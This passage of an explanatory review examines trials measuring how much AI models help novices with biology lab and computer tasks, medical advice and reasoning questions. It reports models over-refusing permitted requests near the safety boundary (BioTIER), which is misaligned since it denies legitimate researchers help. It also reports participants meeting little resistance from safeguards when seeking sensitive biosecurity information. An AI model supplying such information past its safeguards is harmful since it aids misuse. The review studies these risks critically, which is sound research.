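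A trait can predict success without changing how much the model helps. Hong and colleagues looked for traits that do change it, called moderators, only in cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks. They tested reasoning ability, experience in biology, experience with AI and use of YouTube, and none had a significant effect on how much AI helped.

This is weak evidence that the benefit was the same for everybody. Comparing two equal subgroups doubles the standard error, as it would in a trial of novices and experts. To see why, suppose that N people take part, half of them with AI, and that their results have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect is then

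2σ/√N

The estimate for each subgroup rests on only N/2 people, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors, so the standard error of the difference is

√2 × 2σ/√(N/2) = 4σ/√N

If the difference between the subgroups is also half the size of the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its chance error. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so a trial needs 16 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting the difference. For a trial of 153 people, that means about 2,450, and 153 were too few even for the average effect. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to co-author Luca Righetti, who wrote about its lessons for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models.

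The trial did not establish whether experience with AI changes how much AI access helps. Each additional standard deviation of experience multiplied the odds ratio for AI access by an estimated 0.57. Taken at face value, and starting from the odds ratio of 1.8 for the whole group, AI access roughly tripled the odds of success for people with little AI experience and made no difference for people with a lot. We would expect the opposite if novices' problem were a lack of practice with chatbots. But the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 0.28 to 1.16, so the data are also consistent with experience making no difference, or with a slightly greater benefit for experienced users.

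The trial admitted only novices, so it was even less able to compare them with people who know biology. On a 30-point scale of laboratory experience, 84% scored 10 or less. The four-hour course may also have narrowed the differences in AI skill. Even a perfect null result would not have meant that everybody gained the same number of percentage points, because the tests compared odds ratios.

### Why the models did not help more

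Models were already beating human experts on biology exams when the trial began. They also made novices much more accurate in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study done entirely on computers. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and their own but leave open how much each contributes.

Exams may overstate how much a model helps novices. Experts write the questions using the right technical terms, which a novice with a failed experiment may not know. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which in November 2026 introduced a test of models on raw laboratory data, makes the related criticism that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. If this explanation is right, the trial's low uplift is roughly accurate for novices, and somebody with more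 training could get more help from the same models.

Alternatively, the participants may have used the models poorly, in which case more skilled novices could do better. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. That count leaves out images sent to Claude, so the true share may be lower. Righetti argues more generally that a trial like this measures the model's capability and people's ability to use it together, and that many people may be slow to learn. He thinks such trials could therefore understate what AI would do in the real world, though he also takes the result as a sign that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had thought.

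Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that novices who used the models more did better in cell culture. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of additional use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. We might expect a clearer link if poor use was the problem. But nobody assigned people to use the models more or less. A person who is stuck has more reason to keep asking, so heavy use could help people and still be associated with failure. A better test would randomly assign some novices to several weeks of practice with AI before the laboratory work began. If they did no better than novices given a four-hour course, lack of skill with chatbots would be a poor explanation for the results.

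Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than anything else, although the AI group's votes for AI were split among several models.

The preference for video points to tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and watching and find hard to put into words. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos pilot, argues that the bottleneck in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. A correct protocol can still fail because a novice can't turn it into the right series of small actions. If so, a model that communicates in text can offer only limited help, however much information it contains.

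The results by task do not fit this very well. The strongest evidence that AI helped is for keeping cells alive, which depends on clean technique and on judging the cells by eye, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Assembling the DNA depended much more on choosing the right fragments and reagents. People with AI asked for their DNA materials sooner than the others but got them right about equally often, because the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that AI would raise success at DNA assembly from 58.5% to 85.5%, and success at cell culture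 only from 53% to 58%.

The Los Alamos team ran into a cruder version of this problem. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Anyone who knew the machine would have ignored the advice, but it confused the volunteers badly. The team switched to o1, which worked through text and seemed not to make this mistake, though some people found its answers so long that they slowed the work.

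*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis of the trial's chat transcripts by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND. According to the analysis, the models had often given incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and advice had since become more accurate overall. In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model recommends the right ones.

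Lack of training would matter less at steps like this one if models were more accurate. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected one year of progress to change little. They predicted that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks (the median forecast), rising to 11% in 2030. The new analysis gives some reason to think that 7% is too low. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published such a repeat, or a laboratory trial that first gave novices long training in using AI.

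## Up to thirteen hours with several models: the Scale AI and SecureBio study

Novices gained little from AI at the laboratory bench, but models from the same period helped them a great deal with biology on a computer. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Christina Knight and colleagues reported the computer results in February 2026 in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and researchers at two universities. They gave novices access to several models at once and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Most earlier tests put one question to a model and marked one answer, which gives a user no chance to learn, compare answers and try again.

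A gain on computer-based tasks matters most to someone who doesn't have to do the bench work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and the eight-week trial, describes a novice who designs a protocol with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. It calls for experiments on this combination, which it presents as largely unexplored.

### Who did which tasks

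| Task set | Content | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as interpreting figures | 28 | 1.5 hours |
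| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with up to five parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding problems | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Ten people without a technical background answered the 206 questions in the first six sets over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Another 47 people, who had a scientific or technical background and could program in Python, worked on the last two sets. They usually did one task each, and about 15 people worked on each task.

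Zhang and colleagues classed participants as novices if they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The criterion was not strict, since one participant mentioned past laboratory work in their notes. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they were not necessarily novices in AI. The study can't show whether a technical background changes uplift, because participants with one did different tasks from those without.

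The study also assigned AI access differently in the two groups. The ten non-technical participants alternated between working with models and working without them. This accounts for differences in ability, because each person's work with models is compared with their own work without them. But the alternation was fixed rather than random, and participants chose their tasks from a shared spreadsheet, so someone who knew that their next task would be without AI could have picked an easier one. A rule to work on whichever set had the fewest completed tasks limited this choice.

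Alternation also lets one condition affect the other. A person who has just had a model explain cell culture knows more about it on the next question, when the model is off limits, which would shrink the measured uplift. People who resent working without a model may not try as hard, which could enlarge it. In several notes written without AI, participants dwell on how much a model would have helped. With only ten people, the study provides very little evidence about how uplift varies between users, though its 206 questions provide plenty about how it varies between questions.

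The study randomly assigned its 47 technical participants to work either with models or without them. No one could carry what they learned in one condition over to the other, but the groups were very small. If 15 people split about evenly, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 2σ/√15, or about half a standard deviation, so only a difference of more than about one standard deviation would be distinguishable from chance.

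Participants with AI could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others. They could also ask Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, once an hour. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study, and 11% of participants used it. In one case Claude accepted a step in a cell-culture problem, but Gemini explained why it would make the cells come loose. The participant, who would not have had this warning from Claude alone, then looked it up.

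### From 5% to 17%

Overall, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. These estimates adjust for variability, so they differ from the raw scores below. The study's abstract describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", and *From Protocol to Pipette* repeats the claim as roughly four times, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 1 to 4.6, which is an accuracy of about 18%.

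The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. From a starting accuracy of 5%, that means an accuracy about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high. The error in the headline is modest because right answers were rare. On one coding problem, the mean score was 0.167 without models and 0.778 with them. That is 4.7 times as high, but treating the scores as success rates would give an odds ratio of 17.5.

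The table gives mean scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task set | Novices with models | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | Novices without models 0.104; experts 0.310; models alone 0.411 on average |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.277 | Novices without models 0.051; experts 0.222 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | Experts 0.325; models alone 0.492 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | Models alone 0.107 on average, 0.211 for the best |
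| Long-Form Virology | 0.534 | Novices without models 0.582 |

Humanity's Last Exam is the only set in the table where people with models clearly beat the best model working alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a human adds most when a question is open-ended, but the evidence for this is thin. The set had 18 questions, and a score of 0.278 matches five right answers, about one more than the best model's score implies. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 18 runs from about 12% to 51%. A few participants also found questions from this set posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Participants also had up to four hours and could search the web, while each model had to answer from a single prompt, so the extra time and the search results may have helped as much as the human did.

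Long-Form Virology is the only set where models did not help. Participants began with up to two hours to read a published paper describing the method behind the task. People without AI had the most useful document from the start, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of what a model could add. One participant without AI wrote that a model seemed less necessary here than on other tasks because there was less to look up. With so few people, the gap of 0.048 in favour of the internet-only group could easily be due to chance.

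If their explanation is right, a model that mainly finds the right literature would greatly help a novice who doesn't know where to start, but would be of little help to an expert who already knows that literature.

### What more time adds

Every 30 minutes, participants wrote down their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. These checkpoints show how uplift changes as a person keeps working. If h is the time spent, the conditional treatment effect becomes

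t(u, h) = E[Y₁(h) − Y₀(h) | u]

Extra time increases uplift only if it improves the results of people with a model more than the results of people without one.

On most of the task sets, the scores of novices with models rose over time, including on World Class Biology, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and one of the coding problems. The scores of novices without models hardly changed within the time limits. One person working on a coding problem without AI watched a whole video course to understand a single algorithm, and found web searches completely ineffective. A model could have explained the basic terms in minutes, leaving the rest of the time for the problem.

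A short trial would have detected part of the uplift. Three of the sets have questions with several correct options, and for these the researchers also counted how many options a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. By this measure, people with models were closer to the right answer at every checkpoint. But a trial that stopped after half an hour would have missed the later improvement. If, for example, people with a model scored 10% after 30 minutes and 20% after 90, and people without one scored 5% at both points, the shorter trial would measure an uplift of 5 percentage points and the longer one 15.

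More time can also reduce uplift, if people without a model catch up. In the eight-week laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that people with AI typically passed the test of measuring liquids after about two days and people without it after about three, but the pass rates were nearly equal by the end. A trial that records only the final result would miss this gain in speed. The people without AI in the Scale AI study might also have caught up if they had been given a month and a textbook. The study's finding that the gap grows with time therefore applies to a period of hours and doesn't show what would happen with an attacker who has a year.

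Extra time did not raise scores on every task. On one coding problem, neither group scored anything in up to five hours. On Long-Form Virology, the scores of people with models fell slightly over time. The six parts of that task came in a fixed order, so a later checkpoint was usually on a different part, and the decline need not mean that the models became less helpful. People with models did better on the fourth part, people without them did better on the second, third and fifth, and the two groups did equally well on the first.

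The longest task showed no gain from using models, while on the Virology Capabilities Test, which had a 90-minute limit, people with models scored 5.4 times as high as people without. Scale AI's summary of the study nevertheless says that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. Comparing short tasks with long ones can't isolate the effect of time, because the tasks also differ in many other ways. The checkpoints are better evidence because they track the same people through the same task.

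Even the checkpoints have a weakness, because participants could stop before the time limit once they judged that they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. People who stop early differ from people who continue, and the questions they were working on differ too. If the averages for later checkpoints include only those still working, they describe a different group from the earlier averages.

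Confidence may affect when people stop, and it was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups. Participants who said they were 100% confident scored about 0.45 on average with models and about 0.35 without. Models therefore made people's confidence somewhat more reliable, but they also made people more confident, and a person who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to keep working on it. Most of those who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, and an attacker who badly wants to succeed might persist for longer. To measure what persistence adds, researchers would have to assign the time at random, for example by stopping some people after 30 minutes and making others continue for a day.

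### Experts with thirty minutes

The study's most striking claim is that novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. On the three sets in the table above that have expert scores, the novices had up to 90 minutes, three to six times as long.

The claim should therefore be that novices with models and up to 90 minutes beat experts who had neither models nor that much time. This is still notable, because time alone can't explain the novices' success. Novices without models had the same 90 minutes and scored 0.051 on the Virology Capabilities Test. But with more time, the experts might have overtaken the novices with models. To draw level, they needed to raise their score from 0.222 to 0.277 on that test and from 0.310 to 0.413 on the Human Pathogen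 Capabilities Test. Experts can probably use an extra hour better than the novices without models, whose scores barely moved.

A fairer comparison would use the novices' answers at the first checkpoint, after 30 minutes. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, their lead must have been smaller then than at the end, or absent, because their scores rose afterwards. The comparison also doesn't show whether novices or experts gain more from a model, because no expert in the study had one.

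### Trusting the model too little

On most of the sets where the researchers could compare them, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who used models. The model scored 0.492 on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the novices scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, the model scored 0.633 and the novices 0.422. The same is probably true of the Virology Capabilities Test. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that o3 alone scored twice as high as expert virologists on that test's text-only questions, whereas the novices, whose models included o3, scored only a quarter higher than the experts on the questions in their study.

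A simple calculation shows how a person can drag down a good model's score. Let m be the model's chance of being right, r the share of questions on which the user replaces its answer, and n the user's chance of being right on those questions. If the model does equally well on the questions that the user leaves alone, then

score = (1 − r)m + rn

If m = 0.492 and the user is right 10% of the time, a score of 0.253 means that r is about 0.6, so the user would be rejecting about three of every five of the model's answers. The real participants probably rejected fewer. They had several models and didn't always use the best one, and on questions with several correct options, changing one option is enough to make a right answer wrong.

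The participants' written comments fit this account. About 83% of those with models wrote at least once that they had checked what a model told them, and about half wrote at least once that they were unsure which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is only a correlation, and people may defer more on questions that are easy for models.

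Replacing a model's answer helps only where the user is more likely to be right than the model. Experts can often recognize those cases but novices mostly can't, so checking answers may raise an expert's score and lower a novice's. The biologists in Anthropic's trial did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview did alone, while these novices did much worse than the best model. The tasks were too different to say how much of that difference is due to expertise.

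Comparing the novices with the best model is also a little unfair, because the researchers knew which model was best only after marking the answers. Someone choosing a model at random could expect the average score, which was 0.411 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The novices scored 0.413. Part of the skill of using several models is knowing which one to trust, and the novices had to judge that without an answer key.

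Participants also didn't have a clear view of how the models were helping. After each task, they most often said the most useful help was explaining concepts (35%), and only 12% said it was finding errors. But comments written with AI described correcting a major mistake more often than comments written without it, by an estimated 37 percentage points, with a wide interval of 6 to 67.

### A barrier of different heights

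The models had safeguards, but the abstract reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had "little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. Scale AI puts it more strongly, with nearly 90% "indicating no meaningful barriers". Both figures come from comments of a paragraph or more that participants wrote after each task about how it had gone. The researchers prompted them to describe where they got stuck and when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but didn't mention safeguards. A language model then labelled the comments and found complaints about safeguards in 10.4% of cases, and the 89.6% is all the remaining cases.

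People may have had nothing to say about safeguards because many of the questions were ordinary biology, which a model is unlikely to refuse. Some may also have met a refusal and found the answer elsewhere, or given up on the model without reporting it. The figure suggests that refusals rarely stood out as an obstacle on these tasks. It doesn't show that nine in ten people can overcome a refusal, or that models would help with a plainly dangerous request. Zhang and colleagues go well beyond this evidence when they conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" the dangerous use of models in biology.

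The published percentages for these labels match whole numbers out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people must count more than once. The label "LLM refusal" appears in 25% of cases with models and 22% of cases without any. Either it covers something other than a model refusing a request, or many cases are mislabelled. The researchers kept logs of nearly everything participants asked the models, so they could have counted refusals directly, as OpenAI did in its 2024 trial.

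The effect of a refusal depends on the user, because people differ widely in how readily they give up and how skilled they are at getting past refusals. The participants in this study ranged from students to expert red-teamers, whose job includes probing models' safeguards. Their experience may not generalize to a novice who has never encountered a refusal.

The help a person gets also depends on which models they can use. When the researchers gave the Long-Form Virology task to four models with no human involved, two refused most or all of the prompts. A person limited to one of those two would have got much less help than someone with access to all four. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which describes a test of what models refuse and permit, found that the models best at refusing dangerous requests also refused more permitted requests, mostly those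 close to the boundary. Legitimate researchers working near that boundary may therefore lose help too. Safeguards also change, so findings about mid-2025 models may not hold for their successors.

Trials differ in whether participants face this barrier at all: Anthropic's novices, OpenAI's experts and Active Site's participants largely did not. The earlier formula for a user's gain can include the barrier. If s is the share of the model's help that a user gets despite the safeguards, then

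gain = s × c × (1 − b)

With an unguarded model, s is 1 for everyone, so two people with the same knowledge and the same ability to use help gain equally, even if the public version would have given one of them 90% of that help and the other 30%. A trial with an unguarded model therefore overstates uplift for anyone the public version's safeguards would hold back. The Scale AI study left the safeguards on, so the uplift it measured includes their effect, but only for people with the same skill and choice of models as its participants.

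## Members of the public seeking medical advice: prompting skill and interface design

The biology trials had too few participants to show who benefits most from a model. Trials on harmless topics can recruit many more people, and medicine is a close parallel to misuse because in both cases a layperson consults a model with far more expertise than they have. Models like GPT-4o now get near-perfect results on tests of medical knowledge, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and health authorities are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients.

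Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford had about 1,300 members of the public judge medical scenarios, with or without a chatbot. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. People who used the models did poorly. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither the models' high scores on medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients had predicted this.

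The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. Thirty conversations are too few to measure how much each problem mattered.

The first problem helps explain why exam results are a poor guide. As with the biology exams, experts write the questions and have already picked out the relevant symptoms. A person with a headache has to decide whether to mention a stiff neck, and knowing that it matters takes medical knowledge.

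### Where the help gets lost

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured these losses on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. The researchers collected answers from people alone, from models alone and from people using the models. Their main study recruited 650 online workers and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o or to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model from Meta. The researchers gave people a question to answer but did not tell them how to use the chatbot.

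The models' own scores also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. When they required a single-letter reply, as many benchmarks do, the model's accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. When they allowed a free-text answer, the average difference fell to 10 points. Readers of a "model-alone score" therefore need to know which method produced it.

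With free-text answers, GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama alone. Among people using the models, the gap was only 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question unaided. Chang and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. People leave out information, which lowers accuracy more with a strong model because it would otherwise have been right more often. They also catch some of the model's mistakes, which helps more with a weak model because it makes more of them. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o would have raised the benchmark score far more than it raised users' accuracy.

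The model's accuracy was also a poor guide to which questions people would improve on. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's improvement with it was only about 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Noise explains some of this weakness, because only a few people answered each question, but it can't explain all of it. The correlation between people's final accuracy and the model's was about 0.45, and Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been at least 0.88 if people using the model had performed like the model.

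The most revealing conversations are those where the user got the answer wrong although the model alone had been right in all 50 trials. Chang and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o classify what the model had told the user in these conversations.

| What the model gave the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

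In about a third of the GPT-4o cases, the model gave the right answer but the user submitted a different one. In the other two thirds, the model never gave the right answer to the question as the user had put it. Many users asked a related but different question, or left out something essential to a mathematics problem. They could have pasted in the whole question, yet they lost more marks through their prompts than by rejecting right answers. The novices in the Scale AI study, by contrast, seemed to lose marks by overruling good answers.

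Conversation sometimes helped, too. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model alone almost always got wrong but a user of that model got right. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the user the right answer, which suggests that the user's way of asking drew it out. In about a tenth, the model first gave a wrong or unclear answer, then the right one after further messages.

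Overall, the models helped far more often than they hurt. Among people who tried each question alone first, 54% of wrong answers became right with the model and 10% of right answers became wrong. This suggests an addition to the earlier formula for a user's gain. If b is again the share of questions that a user would get right unaided, c the share of wrong answers that the model helps to correct, and l the share of right answers that it spoils, then

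gain = c × (1 − b) − l × b

With c = 0.54 and l = 0.10, somebody who gets 20% right unaided gains 41 points, and somebody who gets 50% right gains 22. People who get more than about 84% right unaided do worse with the model. Real experts would probably lose less than this, because they are harder to talk out of a right answer, so l should fall as b rises. A few of the corrections may also have come from looking at the question again rather than from the model.

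### Simulated users

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. The Oxford trial suggests that this is unreliable, and other studies help explain why.

Chang and colleagues tested several ways of predicting how accurately people would answer each question. The table shows the correlation between each prediction and real users' accuracy on questions the researchers had held back for this test.

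| Method of prediction | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, replying with one letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, writing freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user without special training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulated user predicted people's results better than the model's one-letter replies did, but less well than the model's free answers, which involve no user. It greatly overestimated how well people would do because it didn't make their mistakes. After the researchers trained it on real conversations from the study, it predicted results better than every other method in the table, though its correlation of 0.65 still leaves more than half of the variation between questions unexplained.

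Studies of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user, have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a set of retail tasks. They found that simulation overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Simulation also represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English worst. Because the error varies with both the task and the user, an evaluator can't remove it by subtracting a fixed amount.

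This matters for biosecurity because simulated novices would be a tempting substitute for a laboratory trial that costs almost two million dollars. A model playing a novice has technical vocabulary that a real novice lacks, and telling it to act ignorant doesn't specify which mistakes a real beginner would make. Training on real conversations reduced the problem in *ChatBench*, but training a simulated attacker this way would require conversations with real attackers, and researchers have no obvious way to collect enough of them.

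### Ability with AI as a separate trait

People who know equally little about a subject may still differ in how much a model helps them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) set out to measure this difference using data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI.

Their method builds on item response theory, which testing organizations use to estimate the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Riedl and Weidmann give each person two abilities where an ordinary exam would give them one. In simplified form, if θ is a person's ability alone, κ their ability with AI, and d the difficulty of the question, then

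log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − d

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ − d

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose two people both have θ = 0, so each has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with d = 0 alone. If one has κ = 1 and the other κ = 2, their chances with AI are 73% and 88%. On a harder question, with d = 2, both have a 12% chance alone, but 27% and 50% with AI. A trial that sorted people only by what they know would put these two in the same group and average their quite different gains.

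Riedl and Weidmann found that the data support two distinct abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI, rather than one. In the formula for a user's gain, this means that people with the same b differ in c. The two abilities are still related, since people who did well alone also did best with AI. People who did badly alone gained most, as we would expect given that they had more room to gain.

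Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama raised it by 23. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama alone was less accurate than people alone. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* gives the scores as 56% for people alone, 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. If Llama's errors were unrelated to people's, and users always chose correctly when either had the right answer, users would score about 73%, a gain of only 17 points. The reported gain is an adjusted estimate, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests either that people and Llama tended to fail on different questions or that Llama did better in conversation than when tested alone.

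This study and *ChatBench* both found that the gap between the models shrinks once people use them. But they used the same two models and the same kinds of question, and Riedl and Weidmann say they used existing "human–AI benchmark data". The two papers may therefore analyse some of the same conversations, so their results shouldn't be counted as two independent findings.

Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for the improvement over people working alone, which is what uplift means here. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want a stricter use of the word, because comparing people with and without AI doesn't show whether the model added to the person's work, replaced it, or combined with it to produce something neither could have reached alone. This matters for misuse because almost anyone could get the same result if the model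 replaces the user's work, but far fewer people may be able to if the result depends on the combination.

### Seeing the problem from the model's side

Riedl and Weidmann attribute skill at working with AI to perspective-taking, the ability to work out what someone else knows and adjust to it. People who were better at this did better with AI but no better alone. This is good evidence that perspective-taking is distinct from intelligence, which should have helped in both conditions.

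Some participants began with "Help me answer this question" and did not include the question, as Northeastern University reports. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at mathematics and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old. The incomplete descriptions in the Oxford trial look like the same failure, since a patient who leaves out a symptom may have forgotten that the model can't see them. (About 40% of the AI group in the eight-week laboratory trial never uploaded an image, which may be another example.)

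Perspective-taking also varied within the same person from moment to moment, and the quality of the model's responses changed with it. Fixed traits such as education can't explain this, because each person is compared with themselves. That doesn't prove that perspective-taking caused the better answers, since an easy question might lead to both a clearer prompt and a better reply. An experiment could settle this by asking a random half of the users to consider what information the model lacks.

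Riedl told the university that there is "no special AI skill", only "good old-fashioned soft skills". Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, put more weight on learnable habits specific to working with AI. They had language models label about 27,000 English ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 for the user's fluency with AI, the complexity of the task and any signs of failure. Users had agreed to share these conversations in exchange for free access. The researchers excluded two large groups of unusual conversations from most of the analysis.

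| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the user worked actively with the AI | under 1% | 93% |
| Mean task complexity (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with some sign of failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |

Fluent users refined their requests and questioned the answers, while the least fluent tended to accept whatever they got. Yet fluent users failed more often, which is the paradox in the title. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to fluent users attempting harder tasks. After adjusting for task complexity, conversation length and other factors, they found that greater fluency was associated with more success.

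A failure is visible if it shows in the conversation, for instance because the user objects. It is invisible if the conversation seems to end well but the user leaves with a wrong answer or the answer to a different question. Invisible failures made up 86% of all failures for the least fluent users and 22% for the most fluent. As a share of all conversations, the gap is smaller, at about 21% and 14%, because the most fluent users had many more failures overall. Their rate of invisible failures was still lower, even though they attempted much harder tasks.

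Part of this result follows from how the researchers defined their terms. The labelling model judged fluency from the same conversation in which other models looked for failures. Pushing back makes a user count as fluent, and it also makes a failure visible. Potts and Sudhof also had no record of what people would have done without AI, so their data can't show uplift. The study does describe how people behave when nobody has given them a task. Highly fluent users were rare throughout the 27 months, so a trial that recruits ordinary people will contain few of them.

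### One model, two interfaces

A user's prompting skill matters less if the interface makes up for gaps in it. A medical chatbot could ask about each important symptom in turn, so the patient would not have to guess which ones to mention. To measure how much the interface contributes, an experiment has to change the interface while keeping the model and the kind of user the same.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) compared two interfaces to the same model, GPT-4, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a plain chat window like ChatGPT's. Another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints instead of answers and drew on input from teachers. A control group had only ordinary resources such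 as the textbook, as Knowledge at Wharton describes.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the design of GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm.

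Both groups used GPT-4, so the model can't be the reason one gained more than two and a half times as much as the other. An evaluator who had tested GPT-4 only through the plain chat window would have reported a gain of 48% and might have taken that for GPT-4's uplift. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the tutoring interface was responsible. The teachers' input may have given the model information it lacked in the plain version, which would have helped even without the hints. The word "interface" is often unclear in this way, because it can cover anything from the screen layout to a hidden page of expert instructions.

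The fall in scores after the AI was removed probably came from how students had used the plain version, which Bastani and colleagues describe as a "crutch". PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied its answers, including wrong ones, without understanding them, and misjudged how much they had learned. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report similar harm and add that people give up sooner after having AI help.

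These results complicate the definition of uplift. If using a model changes what people can do unaided, a comparison with people who never had one is correct only for people who haven't yet used one. When the same people alternate between working with and without a model, as in the Scale AI study, what they learn from it can shrink the measured uplift. The school experiment suggests that uplift can also look larger than it is, because people who have come to rely on a model may do worse without it.

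Which result applies to misuse depends on when the attacker needs help. An attacker who can consult the model at every step is like the students during practice, but one who loses access halfway, perhaps because the developer closes the account, is more like the students in the later test and may be worse off than if they had learned the subject from a textbook.

### From patients and students to attackers

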